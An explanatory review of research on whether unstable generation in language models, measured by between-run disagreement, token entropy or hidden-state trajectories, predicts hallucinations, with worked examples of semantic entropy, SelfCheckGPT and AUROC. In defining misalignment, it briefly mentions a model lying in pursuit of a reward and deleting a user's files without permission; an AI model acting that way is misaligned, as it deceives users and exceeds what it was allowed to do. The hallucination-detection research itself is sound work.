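# Whether unstable generation predicts hallucination, factual drift or misalignment in language models

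## What instability and failure mean, and how a link between them is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. It can give different answers to the same question at different times, and its estimate of what should come next can change abruptly in the middle of an answer. Researchers call this behaviour unstable, and many hope to use it to identify answers that should be distrusted, because a developer can measure instability without knowing the right answer. But research groups use the term for different measurements, and the failures they want to catch range from a wrong date to a model that deceives its user.

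### How a model writes, and why runs differ

Models work in tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and the text generated so far, and assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random in proportion to them and adds it to the text.

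*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a toy example with the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words. "Cat" scores 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which yields probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Two runs (a run is one complete output for a given prompt) would pick the same word about half the time. Each run then builds on the word it picked, so one early draw can make two answers diverge.

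A setting known as temperature controls how much chance enters. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates the gaps between tokens and a high one flattens them. For the toy example:

| Temperature | cat | ball | car | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 1.03 |

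Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over the possible outcomes. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign changed. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and for three outcomes it peaks at 1.10, when all are equally likely.

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different totals, which can tip a near-tie between two tokens. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the company's researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen3 model and got 80 distinct outputs,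 which agreed for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and change a model's accuracy.

A language model processes incoming text through a series of layers to produce its outgoing scores. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Krishnamurthy gives the length of this vector in Llama-3 as 4,096 numbers. A trajectory can be the sequence of hidden states during a run, the sequence of tokens, or the sequence of token probabilities. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, follow hidden states from token to token at a fixed layer, and from layer to layer for a single token. When they added a tiny random disturbance to the numerical form of a prompt, the token-to-token trajectory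 diverged from the original in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region. They interpret this as a sign of chaos in the mathematical sense. The finding is about how these models run in general, and they did not sort answers into true and false, so some sensitivity is probably present in good answers as well as bad ones.

### Three families of instability measure

The simplest way to measure instability is between-run disagreement, which involves sampling the same prompt several times and comparing the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use ten samples per question. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, takes 20, and Onofri (2026), in *APORIA*, takes 150 for each of 200 prompts on ten models. Repeated sampling costs money and time, and researchers must also decide when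 two answers count as the same. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers by meaning.

Measuring within-run instability takes only one run and access to its token probabilities. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compute, at every step, the entropy of the next-token probabilities and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those probabilities and the previous step's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they have no token in common. The run's score is the highest sum of entropy and divergence at any step, so a brief spike counts.

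The remaining measures detect irregular hidden states, usually by trying to forecast them. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) fits a straight line through the hidden states of the last few words and extends it by one word. The distance from that point to the state the model actually reaches is the dynamics prediction error. Malone (2026), in *observer*, compresses each state to 64 numbers and fits a linear forecasting model to a sliding window of eight tokens, leaving out the newest so that the forecast is tested on a state not used in the fit.

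A forecast can be wrong even when the text is fine. In *Trajectory Dynamics*, the error is high at the word that overturns a reader's first parse of a sentence, such as "fell" in "The horse raced past the barn fell". Malone at first took spikes in the error as a sign that generation was breaking down, but withdrew that interpretation after further experiments because the spikes occurred at word starts, punctuation and paragraph breaks in good prose.

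Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, also forecast trajectories, but theirs consist of vectors that a separate model computes from the finished text. They fit one forecaster to true answers and another to hallucinated ones, then check which predicts a new answer better. This method requires labelled examples, and it isn't strictly a measure of instability, because a smooth, easily forecast answer can still be classified as a hallucination if the forecaster trained on hallucinations fits it better.

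Token-level entropy and disagreement in meaning can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France opens with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% and "France's capital Paris" 25%. The entropy at the first token is 1.08, close to the maximum for three options, so the answer looks unstable if judged by its most uncertain token. But every run names the same city, so disagreement in meaning is zero. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, correctly, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If the model is certain of every token except the last letter, and evenly split on that, its entropy peaks at only 0.69, lower than for the Paris answer, even though its runs disagree in meaning.

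### Three kinds of failure

A hallucination is fluent output that is false, or that lacks support in the source it should rest on. Finding one requires checking the claims against a reference. In Krishnamurthy's formal definition, a verifier scores each claim from 0 (plainly false) to 1 (fully supported), and the hallucination rate is the average shortfall from 1 over all prompts and runs. A rate of 50% could mean that the model always gets the same half of the questions wrong, or that it gets every question wrong half the time. Asking again exposes the error only in the second case. A wrong answer that the model repeats consistently is a stable error, and the share of error that comes from variation between runs is called error incoherence.

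Below, factual drift means a fall in accuracy from the beginning to the end of a single answer. The literature uses the term loosely. Wilson and Akrout, for example, apply it to sentence-by-sentence errors anywhere in a generated biography. By the definition used here, a biography with one false claim in every ten, spread evenly, contains hallucinations but no drift. Detecting drift therefore requires scoring claims by position and comparing early ones with late ones.

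Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what developers or users intend for reasons other than a lack of knowledge or skill. A fact-check can't identify it, because the same false sentence may come from a model that doesn't have the fact or from one that, as Farquhar and colleagues put it, "'lies' in pursuit of a reward". To tell these apart, researchers have to show that the model can produce the right answer when the incentives change. Many misaligned acts, such as deleting a user's files without permission, also involve no false claim.

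### What a warning score can establish

Most studies in this field report a number called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose ten answers have these instability scores:

| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
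|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |

Four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The wrong answer at 0.10, a stable error, accounts for five of the other seven pairs. Removing it from the test raises the AUROC to 16/18, or 0.89, with no change to the measure itself. A detector's published score therefore depends heavily on which errors the test set contains.

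AUROC also does not measure how often an alarm will be right. An alarm triggered above 0.55 would catch three of the four wrong answers here and wrongly flag one in six right answers. At the same rates, a set of 1,200 answers with only 12 wrong would produce 9 correct alarms and 198 false ones, and the AUROC would be the same. A good score also does not show that a measure adds anything to signals that are easier to obtain. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) gained only about 0.004 and 0.039 on two tasks by adding hidden states to a strong baseline built from outputs.

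A high AUROC shows that instability and error are correlated, but something else may produce both. Possible causes include hard questions and answer length, since a longer answer offers more opportunities for a spike.

Early warning is a stronger claim, because the signal has to arrive while the failure can still be prevented. Chen and colleagues recomputed their score from only the first 50 tokens. For one small model on school mathematics problems, the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.61, which is still better than chance. Even an early signal comes too late if the model has already gone wrong. In Akarlar's experiments on prompts that produced both true and false answers, the true and false runs had diverged by the step after the first sampled token in 23 of 25 cases. Disagreement between runs can flag a risky prompt before the user sees any answer, but only after the model has written several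 answers.

Showing causation requires an experiment that changes the suspected cause. Akarlar copied hidden states between runs of the same prompt, a technique called activation patching. Copying a state from a false run into a correct one, at the most effective layer, made the output false in 87.5% of 24 trials. Copying in the other direction corrected a false run in at most 33.3% of trials, compared with 10.4% for simply sampling again. The control patches all went into false runs, so some of the 87.5% may reflect how easily any disturbance makes a correct answer false. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) also report in *Hallucination Basins* that pushing hidden states towards certain regions makes hallucination more likely.

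These interventions are evidence that the location of a hidden state affects whether the answer is true. They don't show that instability causes false answers, and both works describe hallucination as a stable condition that a model falls into and has trouble leaving. Changing the temperature tests the causal claim more directly. If "cat" were the wrong word in the toy example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the entropy nearly in half and raise the error rate from 66% to 86%.

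### The two positions

Hardly anyone doubts that both unstable and stable failures exist. The quarrel is over how common each is, and which does more harm.

On one view, instability reveals failure. A model that lacks a fact will usually answer anyway, because its training rewarded fluent answers over admissions of ignorance. It spreads probability over several plausible answers, so repeated runs give different ones. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such mutually incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Krishnamurthy describes how a single run can go wrong. Sampling happens to pick a coherent but unsupported word, later words build on it, and nothing in the model corrects the answer. If most errors arise in these ways, a developer can catch them by watching for disagreement between runs or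 a sudden loss of confidence.

The opposing view is that many serious failures are stable. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it as consistently as a true fact, and one rewarded in training for bad behaviour may show it every time. Proponents of instability measures concede part of this. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't detect consistent errors, reward-driven lying or systematic failures of reasoning, and Chen and colleagues set aside a class of "stable-but-wrong" failures. Of Akarlar's 61 prompts, 13 produced a hallucination in all 20 runs, and nine of those 13 asked about things that don't exist, such as a made-up effect in quantum mechanics.

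## The case that disagreement between runs reveals hallucination

### Why a guess should vary from run to run

The argument starts from how a model picks its next word, which *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates with two unfinished sentences. When a model continues "Lionel Messi is a", it puts most of its probability on "footballer" and hardly any on "carpenter", because Messi's name probably appeared many times in its training data. "John Smith is a" gives the model far less information, so different runs will probably name different professions.

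*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) applies the same reasoning to whole answers. When asked repeatedly for the capital of France, a model that has learned the answer will say Paris each time, while one that hasn't might say Naples, Rome and Berlin. Comparing answers detects errors only if the model's uncertainty is calibrated, meaning roughly that it concentrates probability when it is likely to be right and spreads it out when it is likely to be wrong. The paper cites earlier evidence that large models mostly meet this condition.

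Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) tested this premise in *Semantic Uncertainty* by drawing ten answers from a model to each of about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and counting the distinct meanings among them. The answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model got the question right and 3.89 when it got the question wrong. The gap was narrower on CoQA, where the model reads a passage before it answers, with averages of 1.27 for questions it got right and 1.77 for questions it got wrong.

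Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, changed the prompt instead of relying on chance to vary the answers. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from the early 2020s, about 2,000 questions from two sets, then asked again with the answer already begun by a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". The second answer agreed with the first 83–90% of the time when the first was right, depending on the phrase and the question set, but only 33–48% of the time when the first was wrong. Confident and doubtful phrases gave similar results.

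These rates make disagreement a good reason to distrust an answer, but agreement only a weak reason to trust one. GPT-3 correctly answered 34.5% of the questions in HotpotQA, one of the sets. Given that figure and the rates for "It must be", an answer that changed had about a 12% chance of having been right, while an answer that stayed the same had about a 57% chance.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues used this argument to build a hallucination detector for whole passages. The model writes a passage at temperature zero, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. For each sentence in the original, a language model reads the 20 samples one at a time and judges whether each supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. If 5 of the 20 samples support a sentence, it scores 0.75. The team also tried comparisons that need less computation.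 One, which finds the word in the sentence that occurs least often across the samples, worked surprisingly well.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly false. The researchers report the area under the precision–recall curve instead of AUROC. This curve shows what share of the flagged sentences are false as the detector flags more sentences. A detector that guesses would score 0.73, the overall share of false sentences, rather than the 0.5 it would score on AUROC.

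The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.934. GPT-3's own token probabilities, which require only one run, scored as high as 0.875. But nearly three in four of the test sentences were false, so even a mediocre detector would mostly flag false ones. In a harder test, the detectors had to pick out only the wholly fabricated sentences, and passages that were fabricated from start to finish were excluded. Random guessing would score 0.297 on this test. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.532 and the best result from GPT-3's token probabilities was 0.389, so comparing runs still helped, but many of the flagged sentences weren't wholly fabricated.

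The team also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score barely changed on the easier test (from 0.934 to 0.936) but rose from 0.532 to 0.653 on the harder one. The model's own samples were therefore nearly as useful as the Wikipedia paragraph for detecting that a sentence contained something false, but less useful for identifying pure invention. One likely reason is that the model repeats some inventions across samples.

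### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of an answer against other sampled answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced the same year, scores a question by how much its sampled answers differ in meaning. Computing it takes three steps.

The first step is to sample several answers, usually ten, and the second is to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "It opened in October 1998" entails "It opened in 1998", but not the reverse, so they go into different groups. A smaller language model trained to recognise entailment compares the answers. Its input includes the question, so that "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris". The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues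 checked this step against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

The third step is to compute entropy over the groups. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a little-known composer died. Six answers give 1874, three give 1847 and one gives 1881, so the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

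A nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. Other ways of dividing ten answers give these values:

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so ten identical answers score zero whether they are right or wrong. The measure therefore misses stable errors. The score also applies to the question as a whole, not to individual answers. If the composer died in 1847, three of the ten runs were correct, yet they receive the same score of 0.90 as the other seven.

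The original method weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in it. The example above only counts the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues call this simpler version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performs about as well. It also works when a company keeps its model's token probabilities private.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of openly available models. On the largest model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct answers reached 0.79 and 0.66. Semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.5, because the runs hardly differed at lower temperatures and the answers became less accurate at higher ones.

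Farquhar and colleagues extended the tests to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and to five sets of questions, covering trivia, Wikipedia articles, the life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. They computed the entropy from answers sampled at temperature 1, then sampled one more at temperature 0.1 and graded it as the model's real answer. Over the 30 pairings of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wording, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states to predict correctness.

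In one of their examples, the measure correctly flagged a wrong answer. Asked what the protein STARD10 does, a Llama 2 model said that it regulates a signalling pathway. In further runs it said that the protein shapes the cell's internal skeleton, that it suppresses an enzyme involved in forming eggs and sperm, and that it controls how the body processes fats. The reference answer is that it transports lipids. In another example, the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It correctly answered 1 October 1998 in some runs and 1998 in another, but the strict entailment test put these answers in different groups, so the measure flagged a correct answer.

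The classifier in this comparison could in principle have learned to spot any kind of error, including errors that the model repeats. Because it scored lower than semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that arbitrary errors, which vary between runs, make up a large part of what models get wrong. That inference is shaky because the classifier was simple and had only 400 training examples per question set, and because the choice of questions favoured arbitrary errors. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages containing the answers, and they used a version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, without its deliberately unanswerable questions. They explain that such questions are built to induce mistakes and don't in practice produce arbitrary ones. Most of the remaining questions were ones where a model has to guess if it hasn't learned the fact.

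### Measuring disagreement inside the model

Semantic entropy depends on a second model to sort the answers into groups, and each answer is either in a group or out of it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, avoid the sorting by comparing hidden states across runs. They sample ten answers and take the hidden state at the last token of each, from one of the model's middle layers. They use this vector to represent the meaning of the whole answer.

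They then build a ten-by-ten covariance matrix, whose entries measure how closely each pair of vectors matches, and compute its eigenvalues, which measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction. Their score, EigenScore, is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues. It is low when the ten answers share a meaning, because their vectors almost coincide and most of the eigenvalues are close to zero. It is higher when the answers differ in meaning, because their vectors spread in several directions.

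On three models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters and four question sets, EigenScore reached AUROCs between 0.765 and 0.839. Its advantage over simpler measures depended on answer length. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on SQuAD, it scored 0.815, against 0.749 for a measure of how much wording the runs had in common. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, it scored 0.827, slightly below the 0.836 for a simple average of token probabilities. Answers that short vary little in phrasing, so differences in phrasing do little to reduce the simple average's accuracy.

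Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried to detect errors that a model repeats across runs. They suspected that extreme values in the hidden states make a model overconfident, so they clipped the highest and lowest 0.2% of values during generation. This raised AUROC by at most 0.018 on test sets that contained both repeated errors and errors that varied between runs. If repeated errors were common in those sets, clipping exposed few of them.

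All these methods multiply the compute needed for an answer, typically by five to ten. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian way of estimating semantic entropy that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. Kossen and colleagues developed a semantic entropy probe that, once trained, needs only a single run. The probe is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and converts the total into a probability. To train it, they have the model answer many questions once and store a hidden state from each answer. They then sample ten more answers per question, compute the semantic entropy and label each question high or low. They train the probe to predict this label from the hidden state, so nobody has to mark the training answers right or wrong.

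The probes also worked on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. This strengthens the original argument because it suggests that disagreement between runs reflects something already present in the model, not just random sampling. However, a probe might be detecting features of the question that tend to accompany disagreement, such as an obscure subject.

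The probes detected hallucinations on unfamiliar question sets better than similar probes trained directly on correctness, but they didn't match full sampling. They also inherit a blind spot, because a question that the model gets wrong the same way every time is labeled "low" in the training data, just like a question that it gets right.

### Lower scores in 2026

Three comparisons from 2026 give a much less favourable picture. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, ran the established measures as baselines for a detector of their own. Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, combined semantic entropy with many other signals, and Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, compared six detection methods on very small models. The AUROCs for semantic entropy alone line up as follows:

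| Study | Models | Test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT, 30 billion parameters | TriviaQA and CoQA, separately | 0.83 and 0.77 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, 7–70 billion | five sets, averaged | 0.79 |
| Kong and colleagues | Llama 2, Qwen2 and Mistral, 7 billion | four sets, separately | 0.59–0.73 |
| Bera and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion | seven sets, pooled | 0.595 |
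| Cherif | four models, 1.5–3 billion | three sets, pooled | 0.527, after reversing the score |

Most of the difference between the scores in the table must come from the questions, the grading or the way each team implemented the measure, rather than from newer models making their mistakes more consistently. Both Bera et al. and Farquhar et al. used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and Farquhar et al. found that semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 in every model family they tested.

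The questions in BEACON are less favourable to semantic entropy. They include the unanswerable SQuAD questions that Farquhar and colleagues left out, and Bera and colleagues report that the Mistral model invented answers to these consistently. They also include BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, which have only two possible answers for runs to disagree about.

Pooling the sets creates a further problem. An AUROC for pooled data compares wrong answers from one set with right answers from another, so it depends heavily on how a measure happens to rank the sets. The hallucination rate in BEACON runs from 27% on BoolQ to 85% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. A detector that ignored the answers entirely, and gave every question the hallucination rate of the set it came from, would score about 0.78. (That figure uses the sizes that Bera and colleagues list for the seven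 sets. These add up to 6,017 examples, although the stated total is 7,617.)

Bera and colleagues fed 31 measurements into a classifier built from decision trees, including semantic entropy, the consistency between direct and step-by-step answers, and the effect of rephrasing the question. The classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.812 over five random splits of the data, and the best single run among all the classifiers they tried reached 0.825. They conclude that no single signal is enough. But when they trained and tested the classifier within one question set at a time, it scored only between 0.54 and 0.75, so some of the pooled score probably comes from recognising which set a question belongs to. They put the measurements from each set on a common scale, which hides some clues to the set, but others may remain, such as the small number of values that a yes-or-no question can produce.

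The classifier also had the advantage of training on answers already marked right or wrong, which semantic entropy did not. A version with only four measurements, including two forms of semantic entropy and the leading measures of how far the answers spread, scored 0.780, while the full set of 31 scored 0.789 in the same comparison. Most of the gain over raw semantic entropy therefore seems to come from training a classifier on disagreement rather than from adding other kinds of evidence.

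Grading could account for part of the remaining gap. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its vector representation was at least 85% similar to that of the reference answer. They acknowledge that this test is noisy. A correct answer in a full sentence might fail it when the reference is a single name. When Chen, Liu and colleagues changed only how much an answer had to overlap with the reference to count as correct, EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA rose from 0.764 to 0.835.

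Two other results in BEACON suggest that its setup was unusual. On TriviaQA alone, the full classifier scored 0.65, although semantic entropy by itself had scored 0.83 on that dataset in the experiments of Kuhn and colleagues. A classifier that includes semantic entropy among its inputs shouldn't do so much worse. A related measure, cluster entropy, scored 0.28 on the pooled data, far below chance. Reversed, it would score 0.72 and beat every other single measure in the comparison. The low score probably reflects the pooling or an error in the code more than the way models hallucinate.

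The same problems are more severe in HalluScan. Cherif asked four models 50 questions from each of three sets, which gave 600 answers, and sampled five more answers to each question. Semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and Cherif reversed the score before reporting 0.527. He attributes this to very small models converging on popular misconceptions when they are wrong and phrasing their right answers in varied ways. But the grouping step is meant to remove differences in phrasing, so either the right answers differed in meaning or the grouping failed, in which case the result reflects the grouping more than the models. A simpler measure of agreement, also based on five samples, scored 0.638 without reversal, which makes a fault in the grouping more likely.

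HalluScan's three question sets also differ in difficulty. The models hallucinated on 2.5% of the multiple-choice science questions, 74% of the questions taken from Google searches and 93% of those from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Scoring each answer only by which set its question came from would give an AUROC of about 0.91. The best of the six detectors, which has the model rate its own claims, scored 0.688.

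The results in CausalGaze are harder to dismiss because Kong and colleagues report each question set separately. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 with Llama 2 but only 0.59 with Qwen2 and 0.61 with Mistral. EigenScore reached 0.74 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with the 0.827 that its inventors had reported for the previous Llama model of the same size. Kong and colleagues say they used the original papers' settings, but prompts and grading rules can still differ. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method than its inventors did, so these baseline scores may be too low, and the early scores were probably somewhat too high. For models of this size, an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 is a more realistic expectation than 0.8 or above.

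CausalGaze also reports the reverse of the ranking on which Farquhar and colleagues based their claim about arbitrary errors. A small neural network trained on hidden states to recognise false statements beat semantic entropy in every test, scoring between 0.77 and 0.83. So a better classifier can find errors that disagreement misses, at least when it is trained on labelled examples.

The 2026 comparisons only tested models with up to about 7 billion parameters, so their low scores don't show whether the far larger models now in everyday use still produce different guesses from one run to the next.

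## The case that unstable token probabilities within one run predict errors

A single run already produces a probability for every token, and many companies let customers see the probabilities of the leading candidates. If a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens where it makes a mistake, those probabilities could reveal the mistake without further runs.

Some direct evidence of such hesitation comes from *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026), which tested models on tasks that chain together up to 50 simple steps. At the critical tokens, entropy was higher on average when the model got the token wrong than when it got it right. Chen and colleagues argue that some reasoning failures begin when a model "loses the thread" partway through an answer, and that this shows in its token probabilities. They turned the idea into a score for whole runs.

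### Scoring a run by its worst moment

The score is the highest value of I = D + H in a run. At each step, H is the entropy of the token probabilities, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those probabilities and the previous step's. D equals the mean distance of the two sets of probabilities from their average.

Suppose a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and one step later gives them 0.5 each. The average is 0.7 and 0.3, so

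D = ½ [0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3)] + ½ [0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3)] = ½ (0.116) + ½ (0.087) = 0.10.

The entropy of the second step is ln 2, or 0.69, which brings I to 0.79. Two other cases show what the sum hides:

| Previous step | Current step | D | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

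A model that stays evenly undecided scores the same as one that jumps from one certainty to another.

Chen and colleagues tested the score on Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in words, and HotpotQA, supplying the passages that contain the answers. In their most detailed experiments, two small models answered the first 300 GSM8K problems in at most 128 tokens each. The AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. For all their experiments together they give a range of 0.57 to 0.78, although the highest figure in their tables is 0.741. The results on the full question sets were:

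| Model | GSM8K, whole run | GSM8K, first 50 tokens | HotpotQA, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.594 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.687 | 0.618 | 0.662 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.692 | 0.598 | 0.675 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.568 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.643 | 0.565 | 0.603 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.644 | 0.581 | 0.654 |

The score predicts errors better than guessing in every test, including those on larger models. The middle column counts only the first 50 tokens, which gives long and short runs roughly equal chances of a high peak. On the full GSM8K set, this limit removed about two-fifths of the score's margin over guessing. On the 300 problems, it lowered the Qwen model's AUROC but left the Llama model's at about 0.665. On HotpotQA, the limit changed almost nothing, probably because few answers run past 50 tokens.

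### Entropy carries the signal

Abrupt change contributes very little to the score that Chen and colleagues present as a measure of it. On the 300 problems, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, divergence alone had an AUROC of about 0.52. Within the first 50 tokens, it was 0.418, worse than guessing. Peak entropy alone scored 0.650, against 0.657 for the sum of entropy and divergence. The 95% confidence interval for the sum is 0.553 to 0.756, so a difference of 0.007 is no reason to prefer the sum.

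The way the score is calculated explains part of this. D can't exceed 0.69, while entropy over the 50 candidate tokens that Chen and colleagues recorded can reach ln 50, or 3.9, so any very high peak must come mostly from entropy. D is also close to its maximum in ordinary prose. After "New", the most likely token may be "York", and after "York" the likely tokens are different, so the list of candidates changes even when nothing is wrong. In right and wrong runs alike, only about three of the ten most likely tokens at the peak step carried over from the step before. Chen and colleagues suggest that recording only 50 candidates pushed D even closer to its maximum.

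Shuffling the steps of each run barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.657 to 0.652. A measure of how a run unfolds should predict errors less well when the steps are out of order, so this score mostly measures the model's peak uncertainty during the run.

High entropy in a model's next-token probabilities is often harmless. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) examined 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to total entropy, and those with the highest were mainly transition words. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes such high-entropy tokens as forks, where the reasoning could go in different directions. If several of those directions lead to the right answer, high entropy at the fork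 does not indicate an error.

### Early and late peaks

Chen and colleagues accept that correct runs can also have high peaks, and propose using the timing of the peak to distinguish them from incorrect runs. They call an early peak "corrective", because the model still has time to recover, and a late one "destructive". They tested this on 100 further runs of the small Llama model, computing entropy and divergence over its whole vocabulary. The counts of correct answers below are calculated from their percentages.

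| Where the peak fell | Runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the run | 57 | 26 (46%) |
| Second quarter | 29 | 10 (35%) |
| Second half | 14 | 2 (14%) |

The 14% is based on two correct answers. If timing made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between the first and last rows would still occur about 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues also split the same runs more evenly, by where the peak fell within the first 50 tokens. Of the 53 runs that peaked in the second half of that window, 28% were correct, compared with 49% of the other 47. So late peaks probably go with wrong answers, at least for this model.

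The labels imply more than that. Nobody checked whether runs with early peaks had been heading for a wrong answer before the peak, or whether runs with late peaks had been heading for a right one. An early peak may only mean that the model had several ways to begin, such as "First", "Let's" or "To find". In that case, the model corrected nothing and was least certain at the start because the rest of the problem was easy for it.

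### Errors without a spike

Chen and colleagues divide wrong runs into three classes: early collapse, in which instability is already high in the first 20 tokens; "stable-but-wrong" failures, which they set aside; and the remaining unstable errors. A wrong run counts as stable if its instability score falls in the lowest fifth of all runs. This cutoff limits the stable-but-wrong class to a fifth of all runs, so its size can't show how common confident mistakes are. The errors in this class may also change from run to run, since a model could give one wrong answer with stable token probabilities today and a different one tomorrow.

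On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the relation reversed. The AUROC was 0.054, which means that right answers nearly always had higher peaks than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model being stable on most of the questions it got wrong. But the model got only eight of 300 questions right (2.7%), and random guessing among four options would have got about 75. The grader compared the first line of the output with the reference answer. A score that far below chance suggests that it rejected many correct choices, so the reversal may have little to do with logic.

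Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, got a different result on ReClor. They trained a small neural network to predict from token confidence whether a run was correct. Its predictions were modestly better than chance with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and clearly better with a 7-billion-parameter one. Multiple-choice questions may still cause problems for such measures. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models become more confident when they reason before choosing, and that their confidence rises more when they choose wrongly.

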